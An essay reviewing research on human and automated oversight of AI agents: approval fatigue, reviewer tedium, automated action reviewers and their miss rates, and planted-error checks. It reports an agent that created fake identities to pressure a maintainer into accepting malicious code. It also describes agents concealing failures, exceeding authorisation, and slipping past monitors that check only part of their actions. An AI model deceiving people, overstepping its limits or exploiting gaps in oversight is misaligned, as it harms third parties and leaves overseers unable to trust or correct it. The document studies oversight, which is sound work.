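Many users avoid some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Turning off the checks may come from the same dislike of constant interruption as approving requests unread. But it is not a shortcut as the first section defines the term, because the log does not record a review that nobody did. An employer can see that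 the checks are off, but not that an approval was unread.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the coding agent Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users vetting each action beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

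The extra interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying some attention, although interrupting the agent after it acts may be too late to save a deleted file. The shift doesn't necessarily mean that people tired of checking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account republished by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have switched to the setting they already preferred. People who disliked giving the agent freedom may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

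### The precedent of browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. People clicked past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70% of Chrome's. Researchers had widely believed that people ignored browser warnings, but people evidently heed many of them in everyday use. How often they do so varies greatly with the warning and the browser.

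Someone who clicks past a warning may have thought about it first. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people's browsing history affected whether they ignored Chrome's warnings about malicious sites. A person who has visited a site safely for years has some reason to suspect a false alarm.

Obeying a warning also doesn't prove that someone read it. Google redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections so that its layout steered people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. But eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reported that few people understood the text of the warnings the researchers tested. An overseer might likewise reject an AI's request because the "reject" button is prominent, without understanding the request.

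A browser warns people when it has detected a possible problem, whereas a coding agent may ask permission for one routine action after another. Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. If they are right, a coding agent that asks dozens of times a day is likely to get less careful answers than a browser that rarely interrupts.

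### A dangerous request among harmless ones

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text had changed.

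Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison because it was about to replace most manual approvals with the automated check.

The result is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because the right answer was known. It may still exaggerate the problem in ordinary work, because the testers were using a practice environment, where a destructive command could not damage their own work. Also, unless Anthropic placed the dangerous request at random, the figure for long sessions may include more people who click quickly, since they get through more requests.

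The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if people grew bored. It would also fit the prevalence effect, since people who see one harmless request after another come to expect the next to be harmless too. Habitual key presses, which caused many of the misses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, could also explain it. But boredom from a long session cannot be the main cause of the misses, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

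### Eight tutors and a study assistant

Programmers usually approve an agent's actions while working on their own projects, whereas transcript reviewers read other people's chats with an AI. Participants in the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* tried a task related to transcript review, overseeing an AI that graded tests. Most began by grading every test themselves. On reflection they thought it more realistic to check only some, and some participants found it more efficient to skim. They also felt positive about concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the AI's mistakes could just as well be in the others.

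In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a German university's statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, they read anonymised chats and commented on how the chatbot should have behaved, covering at least five conversations a week. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

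The tutors called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and one said the problem was that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had to read whole conversations, some of which they found too long, and one tutor eventually didn't want to read any more. They still found the workload manageable and felt free to do the task in their own way.

They were most troubled that they could not see whether their comments had any effect. Seven of the eight raised this in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. The chatbot changed in response to their comments only once, in the ninth week, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them affect students. One tutor described reporting the chatbot's mistakes as "a dopamine hit", which resembles the pleasure in catching errors that is part of the second section's model. That pleasure presumably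 fades if nothing happens after a mistake is reported.

The tutors also lacked a clear standard. One realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Nobody can calculate a miss rate for such a reviewer until someone decides what counts as an error, and greater effort by the tutors would not have settled that.

In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface, one of which altered the chatbot itself.

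| Change | What it did | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by length and other features | Seven of the eight valued the control and could pick more stimulating chats, but the work remained repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors show one another a chat with a comment | Gave tutors a sense of community, which some wanted to extend to students |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
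| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to discuss chats with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | Allowed more direct help, but created little connection because students were anonymous and could not reply |
| Change in the chatbot | Used tutors' earlier comments to make explanations shorter and hints less revealing | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but tutors wanted continuous changes and still doubted their effect |

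After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, meaning they better understood their goals and how well they were doing. Tutors also tended to rate the interface as easier to use. Their ratings of how stimulating the work was varied more than before, which suggests that the changes helped some tutors but not others. But tutors found the work slightly less tolerable, possibly because the end of term was busy, and all but one rated it as equally or less sociable than before. Peer sharing may have made them notice how little contact the job usually involved. It is impossible to tell from the ratings which change helped, because all six were introduced together and tutors used them for only about three weeks.

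If tutors use the popular conversation filter to find interesting chats, they are less likely to see mistakes in dull ones.

A better interface could not have resolved the tutors' main complaint, because that required someone to act on their comments and someone with authority over the course to decide how the chatbot should behave. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the chatbot's answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that reviewers who learn from the system they are checking may become less able to judge it independently.

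The study is good evidence that oversight can be tedious even in small amounts, but weak evidence that tedium leads to missed errors, because the researchers did not measure how closely the tutors read or what they overlooked. The tutors also had other, more satisfying duties, unlike someone who reviews transcripts all day.

### How developers check an agent's code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All of them regularly used coding agents, and twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer.

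These developers began overseeing the agent before it started work. Some listed files it must never delete, and many worked out a detailed plan with it or divided a task into small parts. They rarely watched the agent while it ran, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They reviewed its output afterwards.

Developers planned carefully partly to have less to review and repair later. A dislike of reviewing could therefore help if it leads people to prevent mistakes. A rule against deleting a folder still works when nobody is reading the log. The developers' interest in plans also fits Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than individual commands.

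When they did review the agent's work, the developers used four ways to avoid reading everything:

- Some checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- Some relied on tests, and took a pass as proof that the code was correct.
- Some glanced over summaries, lists of files or the names of functions for anything odd.
- Some trusted the agent when they were working with an unfamiliar tool or programming language.

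Each method can miss a particular kind of error. An agent may depart from its plan and describe its work wrongly. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and always sounded confident. Tests catch only the faults they cover, so they missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

The developers mostly attributed these habits to the amount of code and the effort of understanding it. One compared an agent's code to somebody else's handwriting, which takes longer to read than one's own. After asking for a small correction, a developer might have to read everything again, because the agent could have changed other parts too. The developers did not clearly say, however, that they cut reviews short because reading felt bad. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the habits as necessary adaptations to the amount of work, although two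 of the researchers initially disagreed about whether to call the habits risky shortcuts.

Aversion has even less to do with why people trust AI's work in areas they don't know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and the code "looked legit" to him, but he might not have recognised a mistake.

Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on his knowing exactly how the code worked. He might also have to explain it in a meeting, where people would notice if he hadn't read it. Developers were more relaxed about prototypes, and one was happy to let the agent "run wild" if he only needed something to demonstrate. How closely they looked seems to have depended on how serious a mistake would be and who would notice it.

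These developers were experienced and mostly gave agents small tasks. Skipping live monitoring matters less when an agent finishes quickly and the developer can read the result. Anthropic now promotes agents that can work for hours, and in that time an early mistake may affect a lot of later work.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer".

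On their account, an agent produces more material than its user can follow, so the user starts approving things quickly. Relying on the agent also leaves the user out of practice at the underlying task and worse at spotting mistakes. Companies may then use the careless approvals to train the next version of the agent, which could make careful oversight even harder.

The first part of this argument has the most support. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, though the two papers are not independent because Passi is an author of both. Mitchell and colleagues also cite users who complain about supervising agents, including one who found the process "stultifying". Anthropic's planted commands provide further evidence that people often approve requests they should refuse.

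The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who use AI to do a task, some of which found weaker critical thinking and a loss of skill. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. But those people had handed over the writing, whereas an overseer who looks for mistakes all day at least practises finding them, even if their ability to do the original task declines.

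The fall in refusals during Anthropic's sessions does not settle the matter either, because the testers might have recovered by the next morning. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months and compare how many known errors they caught at the start and at the end. It would also need a comparison group that kept doing the underlying work without AI, since people might get better or worse at spotting errors for other reasons.

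The effect on training is a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential feedback loop. Suppose an agent can report the same faulty work either frankly or in a smooth, confident summary. An alert reviewer would reject both, but a tired one might approve the smooth version. If the developer treats approval as success, training will reward the smooth summary, and later reviewers will have more trouble noticing the fault.

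Each link in this loop is plausible, since developers train models on human feedback and people tend to prefer models that agree with them. However, the loop only works if developers rely on approvals without checking whether the work was good. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, but that research doesn't show an agent deliberately taking advantage of a tired reviewer.

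They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Part of their reply is that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while following a long plan. This explains why supervising an agent is harder and why a lapse can do more damage, but it does not show that people cannot learn to do it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often, which could be an early sign of adaptation, although Anthropic's figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

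### Teachers who left wrong marks uncorrected

Reviewers can accept an obvious mistake even when the review is neither long nor tedious. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the others saw a version with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or an AI, and asked them to give their own mark.

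The table shows how far the teachers' marks were, on average, from the fair mark. The figures for lenient marks come from the news site Silicon Canals.

| Original mark | Teachers told it came from a colleague | Teachers told it came from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger. This is evidence of automation bias. Goulas and colleagues link more than half of the effect to how capable and responsible the teachers thought the AI was. For lenient marks, the difference in how fully teachers corrected them could easily be due to chance.

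The AI label accounts for only a small part of the error. The original mark was three points out, and even when teachers thought a colleague had given that mark, their own marks were still well over one point out on average. A long queue or a lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because they had only one exercise to check and the right and wrong answers were pointed out. They may have stayed close to the first number they saw, or disagreed with the researchers about what a fair mark was.

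Some evidence from education suggests more active oversight. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a trial with 354 university students in which an AI suggested feedback on essays. Teaching assistants accepted 88% of the AI's judgements about how well essays met the marking criteria and corrected the other 12%. The resulting feedback led to better revisions than feedback from people alone. But the AI's suggestions may have produced most of the benefit, and the correction rate does not show how many mistakes the assistants missed.

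### The maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026, outside any experiment on reviewers, a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from doing something harmful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve hacking challenges, and had deliberately given them internet access. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer of the project to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused.

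This reviewer worked on the outside project and was not one of AISI's overseers. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The maintainer's decision shows that a person can resist an agent's deception and social pressure. But we can't estimate from one refusal how often people would catch such attempts, and AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The maintainer was also in a very different position from someone who approves their own agent's routine commands. A stranger's proposal invites suspicion, and accepting this one could have harmed a project the maintainer was responsible for.

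AISI's staff later examined all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert reading of the agents' records. The report describes what they found but not how they experienced the reading, which may have been tedious, unsettling or absorbing. The tutors' boredom with chats about statistics is a poor guide to how people react to transcripts in which an agent invents identities and tries to deceive real people.

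## Redesigning the review task

Employers can change which cases reviewers see, how long they work and what they learn about the results. Most changes that researchers and developers propose aim to relieve tedium. A few also address distress, though others could make it worse. Almost none address eeriness.

### Fewer cases, chosen by what could go wrong

The most direct remedy for tedium is to stop asking people about actions that can do little harm. An employer can sort an agent's actions by how much damage a mistake would cause and how easily someone could undo it. Reading a file changes nothing, and a programmer can usually reverse an edit if the project keeps old versions, but deleting a customer database may be permanent.

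Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most manual approvals, sorts actions in roughly this way. According to Anthropic, the agent may, without a check, read and search files and edit files within the user's project, since the user can review those edits later. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to an automated reviewer.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, an enclosed area that it needs permission to leave. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from within OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 required a decision.

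Sorting fails when a rule treats a dangerous action as harmless. An agent could introduce a serious fault through an ordinary edit, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions might act inside the sandbox, which their automated reviewer does not check. Users tired of interruptions may also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had let it run any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode ignores such rules, which in practice allow almost anything.

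### Automated first review

A second AI model can check the remaining actions, so that people review few or none of them. Anthropic's automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous. A quick first check errs toward flagging actions, and a slower one re-examines those it flags. The slower check cuts false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

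The developers report these miss rates for their complete systems:

| Developer | Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
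| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The 17% figure comes from the most realistic test, but that test covered only 52 actions, nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear.

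Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Developers may let an automated reviewer miss more errors because people dislike interruptions. OpenAI, for example, accepted a slightly higher miss rate in its automated code reviewer because users bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

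In medicine, automated first review has some support from research with real patients. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI assistance in mammography reduced the reading workload without a meaningful rise in cancers that appeared between screenings. But *From model failure to system harm* notes that sorting alerts can reduce physicians' work while giving other staff more to do.

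### A queue of 1,000 actions cut to 40

Whether filtering reduces missed errors depends on how many errors the filter misses and how much better people review a shorter queue. Suppose an agent requests approval for 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. These figures and the miss rates below are assumptions.

At first, one person reviews all 1,000 requests, gets bored and misses 80% of the dangerous ones. The employer then adds a filter that approves 960 requests and sends the other 40 to the reviewer. The filter wrongly approves two dangerous requests, so the reviewer receives eight dangerous requests and 32 harmless ones. If the reviewer used to spend 10 seconds on each request, they can now spend more than four minutes on each in the same total time. We assume that their miss rate falls to 30%.

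| Dangerous actions per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in the filter | 0 | 2 |
| Seen but approved by the reviewer | 8 | 2.4 |
| Caught | 2 | 5.6 |
| Total missed | 8 | 4.4 |

The filter removes two dangerous actions from review, of which the bored reviewer would have caught 0.4 on average. Of the other eight, the reviewer would have caught 1.6 and now catches 5.6 by paying closer attention. The reviewer therefore catches 3.6 more dangerous actions each day, a gain of four minus a loss of 0.4.

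If f is the filter's miss rate and m is the reviewer's miss rate on the shorter queue, the share of dangerous actions that both miss is

f + (1 − f)m

The combined miss rate here is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Filtering helps only if this is lower than the reviewer's miss rate without the filter. With the same filter, a careful reviewer who missed 30% of dangerous actions in the long queue and 15% in the short one would go from three misses a day to 3.2. With a filter that misses 70%, even the bored reviewer would improve only from eight misses a day to 7.9.

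Because of the prevalence effect, the reviewer will probably miss a smaller share of the dangerous actions in the shorter queue, where they are much less rare. But a fall from 80% to 30% is a guess, and part of any improvement might come from the reviewer flagging more of everything, including harmless actions. The employer could also give the reviewer other duties once the queue is shorter, which would leave no extra time for each case.

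Anthropic's test suggests that inattentive people rarely catch what an automated reviewer misses. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands the reviewer let through, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

The employer can estimate how many dangerous actions the filter misses by having someone check a random sample of the 960 approved actions. A daily sample of 50 would contain a dangerous action about once every ten days, so the checking would be very tedious.

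### What remains after filtering

A filtered queue can be less boring but more distressing. Suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot involve suicidal thoughts. A reviewer who reads 40 conversations chosen at random will usually see one or two of these, but nearly all of the 40 may be about suicide if a filter selects them. Even someone who used to read all 1,000 would lose the ordinary conversations that gave them some relief.

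The remaining cases may also be harder to understand. In OpenAI's example, the automated reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer alternative for four, leaving three for the user to decide. Auto mode in Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person who has not followed the agent's work must then decide how to handle one of its more unusual problems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how people experience these decisions.

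The second section's model predicts that reviewers who dread finding problems will look less when problems are more common. In the example above, the filter raises the share of dangerous actions from one in 100 to one in five, which could discourage such a reviewer. Mixing harmless cases back in would give reviewers some relief, but it would also restore some of the tedium and make errors rarer in the queue. This might be worthwhile for conversations about suicide but would make little sense for routine computer commands.

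A filter that selects unusual transcripts would probably also give reviewers a larger share of eerie ones. It is not known whether reviewers would avoid those transcripts or read them more closely.

### Breaks, session limits and rotation

Breaks could relieve boredom and give people time to recover from upsetting material. European Union rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that this limit is a precaution that lacks clear evidence. They had screeners examine simulated X-ray images of cabin baggage for 60 minutes. One group worked continuously, and the other took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, but the screeners who took breaks reported less distress. X-rays of luggage are not upsetting, so this distress presumably came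 from the strain of the task. Breaks may therefore be good for reviewers even when they don't prevent misses.

Breaks can also change how readily people raise an alarm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that mammogram readers recalled fewer women for further tests the longer they worked, and that a short break only partly restored the rate. Because the decline came mostly from fewer false alarms, the researchers recommend letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose. The same finding might favour more frequent breaks for someone overseeing an AI agent, if a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a miss could be disastrous. But the breaks would help only if the reviewer also caught more real errors after them, and the mammogram readers did not clearly catch more cancers after theirs.

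Session limits probably matter most when reviewers cannot control the pace. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* explains that detection falls more steeply when items arrive quickly, the task relies heavily on memory and the signals are faint. A person watching several live agents could face all three conditions, while someone reading a finished transcript can slow down or go back.

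Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running work among several people, but did not test these measures. Rotation would make the work more varied. With distressing material, it would reduce each person's exposure but expose more people. A reviewer who takes over halfway through an agent's task may lack the context to recognise a mistake. But restaurant inspectors reported more violations at restaurants that were new to them, so a new reviewer may notice things that a colleague has come to accept.

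### Five characteristics of good work

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* uses the SMART model, an existing theory of job quality, to suggest how oversight software could improve the work itself, which shorter sessions do not do. Parker and Knight published the model in 2024, drawing on decades of research into how the content and organisation of jobs affect workers. Its name comes from five characteristics of work.

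| Characteristic | What it means | Example for AI-graded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work is varied and uses different skills | Offer a mix of exercises and types of mistake |
| Mastery | Workers understand their role and know how well they are doing | Show how certain the AI is about each type of exercise |
| Autonomous | Workers have some control over timing and methods | Let reviewers sort tests and save some for later |
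| Relational | Workers have contact with colleagues and the people they affect | Let reviewers discuss unusual answers or encourage students |
| Tolerable | The workload is manageable and duties do not conflict | Make clear that reviewers need not regrade every test |

The researchers ran four workshops, each with three people who had marked tests in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, then discussed what they needed and designed paper versions of a better interface. The researchers identified four needs from the discussions: understanding their role, understanding the AI, doing something meaningful and having contact with others. They matched these needs to the five characteristics and drew up twelve points for designers to consider.

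The five characteristics come from earlier research on jobs, and the workshops illustrate how they might apply to oversight. The researchers did not test whether the suggested features make people more satisfied or better at finding errors.

Some design choices that reviewers like could make oversight worse. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test because it tempted them to regrade everything. Without it, the record would not show which tests a reviewer had examined. Two groups gave the AI a human or animal character to make the work more enjoyable. The researchers warn that this could bias reviewers or lead them to rely on the AI too much. A humanlike character might also be eerie.

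### A choice of cases and order

Reviewers who can choose the order of their cases can break up dull work or put off a distressing case until they feel ready. All four workshop groups wanted to sort the tests or put them into categories. One participant wanted to start with those the AI was least sure about, "where they need me most". Others favoured tests with zero or full marks, or with marks just below a pass. Choices like these could make review more interesting and direct attention to the cases where errors are most likely or most serious.

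Reviewers who can choose what to check may also look for only one kind of error. One participant concentrated on tests with full marks because it seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. Reviewers who do what feels best may therefore correct harsh marks and leave generous ones alone. Similarly, reviewers of AI decisions on welfare claims might look for wrongly refused applicants and neglect fraud.

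An employer could reduce this bias by letting reviewers choose the order of the cases but requiring them to review the whole set. If a reviewer cannot face some material, the software could let them pass it openly to a colleague, which many moderators on quotas cannot do. The worst cases could then pile up with the most tolerant or least assertive reviewer. Letting reviewers choose how to view the material seems to help less, since blur and greyscale did not reduce negative feelings in the experiments described earlier.

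### Visible results

Work feels less tedious when people can see what it achieves, and the statistics tutors complained mainly that they could not see any effect of their comments. The workshop researchers suggest showing reviewers how many AI errors they have found and how many students passed because of their corrections.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar problem at airports, where real threats are so rare that screeners would get almost no feedback on their detection without projected threat images. The paper cites evidence that feedback motivates people and that this motivation can improve their performance.

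A display of past successes changes least often where review is most tedious. If an agent makes one serious error a month, even an excellent reviewer will see the same total on most days. Showing how many approvals were correct would give reviewers more frequent feedback but could also teach them to look less, as described earlier. The workshop researchers add that showing reviewers how many tests they have left unchecked might overwhelm them or push them back towards regrading everything.

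### Doctors who did not notice a failing AI

Some designs make reviewers do part of the task themselves. In cognitive forcing, people must form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to stop people from settling on the AI's answer too soon.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had set its accuracy to fall from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in each subsequent set of ten. In the last ten, the sound did not match the picture on the screen.

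Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified each sound on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied so much that this gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

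Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the failures of those who judged first. They had already listened to the recording and committed to an answer, and the accuracy of these first answers did not decline. From the second block on, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

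What they mostly failed to see was that the AI had become unreliable. Nobody told them which answers were correct, and believing the 96% figure gave them a good reason to defer. Suppose that a physician is right 75% of the time and that their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 96% of the time and the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89

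If the AI's accuracy is really 50%, the chance is only 25%. A physician who listened to the recording again would still not know which figure to use. Physicians' trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own first answers fell faster, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians questioned their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI.

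Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked and could reject the AI's advice, but they lacked accurate knowledge of the system.

Physicians in the trial had no other information about the patient, such as vital signs, which might have revealed the AI's mistakes. But the AI's failure may have been easier to notice than a gradual decline over several months, because it happened within 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor the AI's results across many patients, because they can detect a change more easily than a busy physician can. A follow-up trial could tell half of the physicians how accurate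 the AI had been in the previous block and test whether this helps more than judging first did.

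## Checking and rewarding the reviewers

An approval looks the same in the log whether or not the reviewer read the case, even when the job is well designed. The employer can learn more by planting errors, having someone repeat part of the work, or checking the records for signs of attention. But reviewers will adapt to whatever the employer measures, especially if their pay depends on it.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

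Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the image of the bag again with the fake removed.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bags contained a fake threat. The researchers compared screeners' scores on the fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items on average. A catch rate on the fakes one standard deviation above average went with a catch rate of about 85% on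 the real items.

The scores are therefore informative, but they overstate how well the screeners did on real items, because the screeners caught a larger share of the fakes. The average catch rate for fakes also rose over the four years, to around 90%. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the pictures, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Some fake threats are easy to recognise. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it. A screener who learns to spot these oddities could score well without getting better at finding real threats.

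A fair score for one person also takes a lot of planted items, because some are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took an average of 214 planted items per screener. If an overseer read 50 transcripts a day and 2.9% of them were planted, as at the airport, reaching 214 would take 148 working days. An employer could judge a whole team much sooner by pooling its results.

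### Known answers in labelling work

Companies that pay people to label data call their planted items gold questions. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can work together to identify these questions and then give them more attention than the rest. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a small pool of questions makes this easier because the same ones recur.

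*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that the biggest threat to checks that use gold questions, whose answers are already known, is a task where nearly all the answers are the same. Approving an agent's actions is such a task, so randomly chosen gold questions would rarely expose a reviewer who approves everything. The employer has to plant far more harmful actions than reviewers normally see, which may make the planted ones stand out.

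Labellers who compare two chatbot answers pose another difficulty, because careful people often disagree about which is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a labeller who takes care over a share θ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If a is the share of careful people who would choose the expected answer, the labeller chooses it with probability

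θa + (1 − θ)/2

When a is 0.6, a fully careful labeller gives the expected answer 60% of the time and a completely careless one 50%, so it takes many questions to tell them apart. When a is 0.98, the figures are 98% and 50%, so fewer questions are enough. Good gold questions therefore have an answer that nearly every careful person would give, and they also need to look like ordinary questions. In an experiment with paid online workers, questions chosen this way revealed more about how people worked than the usual attention checks, which tell the reader to pick a particular answer.

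### Planted errors in the review of AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Any employer who does this in live work needs to make sure the planted errors can do no damage. Anthropic's coding study took this precaution with the dangerous command it planted.

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The systems caught between 30 and 71 errors each. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also find omissions harder to notice. An employer who plants only false statements will not learn whether overseers notice when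 an agent's report leaves out a failed test.

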